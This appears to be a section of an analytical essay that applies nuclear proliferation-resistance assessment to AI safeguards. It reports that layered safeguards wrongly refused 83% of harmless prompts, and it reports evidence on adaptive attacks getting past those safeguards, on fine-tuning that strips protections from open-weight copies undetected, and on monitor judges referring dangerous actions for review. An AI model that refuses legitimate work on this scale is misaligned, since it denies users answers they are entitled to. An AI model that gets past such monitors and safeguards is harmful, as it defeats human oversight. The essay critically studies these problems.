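Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight chat models, using attacks that adapted to each defence, and compared which harmful requests got past each one. For every pair of safeguards, the overlap in failures was statistically indistinguishable from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the test could not show whether similar designs were the cause. In every reliable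 comparison, the rate calculated from the safeguards' separate scores was lower than the actual rate at which attacks got through all seven.

Nuclear analysts face the same problem when one camera covers several steps. AI researchers have an advantage because they can attack the complete system as often as they like and measure directly how often its safeguards fail together.

### Why downloaded weights leave nothing to inspect

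When someone diverts material from a nuclear plant, the remaining stock no longer matches the records, and inspectors can measure the difference. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no missing quantity to find. Whoever made the copy can then fine-tune it on ordinary computers, and an outsider has no obvious way to distinguish this from other computing.

The Generation IV International Forum working group warns that detection estimates for work outside declared plants may be very uncertain unless the work produces heat, visible construction or another obvious sign. Fine-tuning a small model produces no sign that an outsider is likely to notice. An assessor could enter a detection probability close to zero, but that figure would be the same for nearly every downloaded model, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between safeguards.

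Some evidence may appear later. Casper and colleagues describe methods for identifying a model's predecessor from its weights, which can help investigators trace a modified model if someone publishes it. Tse and colleagues suggest watching public collections of modified models and studying the abuse of similar hosted models. Neither approach would reveal someone who keeps a modified copy private.

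The detection measure still applies to steps that don't involve the model. A supplier may notice a suspicious order whether the buyer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. An assessor could use the measure for a complete pathway, but most of the credit would belong to the supplier rather than the AI developer.

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can change the model's behaviour, as with downloaded weights, but the developer can inspect the training data and the resulting model. The developer can also detect an attempt at misuse, block it and close the account. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far when it argues from the shared vulnerability that restrictions on open-weight models miss the main problem.

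### Reviewers and false alarms

Detection resource efficiency compares the electricity a plant supports with the days inspectors spend on it. AI developers publish how much computing their classifiers use and some false-alarm rates. Figures for staff time are harder to find, although people often have to decide what to do about a flagged account.

Yang's experiment shows how much this omission can matter. The layers could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Counting these as catches makes the judge look good, but they are misses if nobody is available to review them. Counting referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred more often. When referrals counted as misses, adding the fixed rules to groups of three judges caught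 86 actions that the judges had missed, but only 31 when referrals counted as catches. A high detection rate can therefore depend on review work that the developer's staff still have to do.

Adding layers also increases false alarms, because any one layer can block a request, whether it is harmful or harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from separate tests of their seven safeguards that the combination would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts. The complete system refused 83%. Their set-up was experimental, and no company could sell a service that refused so many harmless requests.

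The nuclear measure does not count the harm of refusing legitimate users. A false alarm at a nuclear plant mostly takes up the time of inspectors and the operator. A false alarm in an AI safeguard may deny an answer to a doctor or biologist who plays no part in running it. An assessor who counted only the developer's effort could therefore prefer a system that saves staff time by refusing too many people.

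The IAEA can increase inspections as anomalies appear, which gives it more confidence for less effort. This practice carries over easily to AI safeguards, where two-stage classifiers save effort in a similar way.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear controls depend on scarce material that inspectors can count and that is handled mainly by governments, and that AI differs in each respect. Most of them are criticising proposals to regulate AI through something like the IAEA, so not all of their objections apply to a method of assessment.

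The easiest premise to accept is that weights can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models that spread cheaply once someone releases their weights. The Generation IV method does cover copied equipment, but a state has to build each copy, while a copied file is ready to use. The nuclear comparison works better before release, when a developer can still guard the weights or decide not to publish them.

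On counting, AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that a group of suppliers can deny to everyone else. The closest equivalent is computing power. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think the two technologies are similar in this respect, because training an advanced model requires specialised chips and the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But according to AI Frontiers, smugglers have taken advanced chips to China despite export controls, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

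How well the measures fit depends on the pathway. Chips are a real barrier to training a leading model, and an assessor can count them at least roughly. But if $200 of computing is enough to alter a small open-weight model, the need for chips hardly limits who can do it. The critics are right that an assessor has nothing useful to count on that pathway.

The Generation IV method has separate measures for thieves and saboteurs, so the objection that nuclear methods consider only states, while anyone can use AI, is partly a misunderstanding. These measures fit attempts to steal weights from a company fairly well. But they assume that guards can detect an intruder and then delay or stop the person, and someone who has lawfully downloaded a model can use it without passing any guards.

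The larger number of actors also makes assessment harder in practice. Nuclear analysts can study one host state at a time, while an open-weight model is available to every type of actor at once. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so models have many sources as well as many users. An assessor could examine several types of actor separately, as TOPS did, but could not tell a developer which type will use the model.

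*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defends the aim of non-proliferation against such doubts. It proposes keeping the most dangerous AI abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors through export controls, information security and safeguards in the AI systems themselves, though it concedes that complete assurance may be unattainable. Its proposals are most convincing for models still on a developer's servers, and they include no way to recover weights that are already public.

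Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use, while the same AI system can help design a medicine or a poison. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is when they describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, since some countries have used it to recycle fuel for power reactors. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, while no comparable measurement separates a model's harmless knowledge of chemistry from its dangerous knowledge.

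AI systems also vary more than reactors do. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that nuclear plants follow a small number of well-understood designs, whereas AI systems have many possible designs and ways of failing. It still finds the general principles of nuclear defence in depth useful. Lists of pathways for AI are therefore likely to be less complete and to go out of date sooner, but they may still be worth making.

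Despite these objections, an assessor can still ask how hard a pathway is. If an open-weight model's safeguards are cheap and easy to remove, the cost and difficulty measures can reflect that. The detection measure has a deeper problem because it depends on how likely inspections are to succeed, and no one inspects private copies.

### Which of the 2013 criticisms also apply

The National Research Council committee complained that analysts relied on expert judgements without recording how they had obtained them. The complaint applies to only part of an AI assessment. A researcher can fine-tune a model and measure the result, and others can repeat the experiment, whereas nobody can ask a government to divert plutonium as a test. Assessors still need judgement to connect the result to harm, for example when they estimate how long attackers would keep trying. The committee's advice on choosing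 experts and making them explain their reasons would be useful for those judgements.

Missing uncertainty analysis is a problem in both fields, but AI researchers can correct it more easily. Rerunning an attack with different random settings has already overturned some claims about tamper resistance. Yang reported every result under both ways of counting referrals and withdrew seven provisional conclusions during the analysis. Tse and colleagues warn that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and want developers to account for this when using the estimates.

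The committee also found that people mistook structured opinion for objective measurement. The danger in AI is slightly different, because the measurements are real but may depend on choices that have little to do with the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues changed the number of steps needed to restore a capability without changing anything the model could do, so that number is not a fixed property of a model in the way its size is. They even made the unfiltered model slower to learn the subject than the filtered one.

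The committee's warning that assessments go out of date applies even more to AI. It wanted analysts to reassess a fuel cycle at key stages of development, which could be years apart. The resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* faced a serious challenge about a year after publication. Results can even change during a study. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's experiment, the provider supplied a different version of one model than Yang had requested. Most of these changes were visible only because Yang had recorded the version used for every request.

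Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a significant change to a model's training, design, tools or form of release. Retesting helps with the next model or a hosted one, but not with open-weight copies that people already have. If an old assessment of a reactor turns out to be wrong, its owner may still be able to strengthen inspections.

Adversaries who adapt are a problem for any fixed score. In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the most effective safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another kind that had one-thirtieth of the search budget. Unlike nuclear analysts, AI developers can pay skilled people to attack the real system. But a test covers only the methods those people think of, and attackers can quickly share new ones.

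The committee's criticism that officials rarely used formal assessments applies less to AI, because companies already use tests to decide on releases. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners examined the open-weight model GLM-5.3 before hosted access was widened and the weights were then made public. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against its own danger thresholds before releasing it.

But these cases raise Acton's worry about SAPRA, that a sponsor may use an assessment to defend a choice it has already made. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.AI, which helped write the framework that presents the release as a good example. OpenAI published its definition of the "High" danger level, but not the internal thresholds it had set for biology and chemistry. Both companies wanted to release their models, and an outsider can't tell from their accounts how bad a result would have had to be to stop them.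 AI assessments may be more vulnerable to this than nuclear ones, because the same company often builds the model, designs the test and decides whether the model passed.
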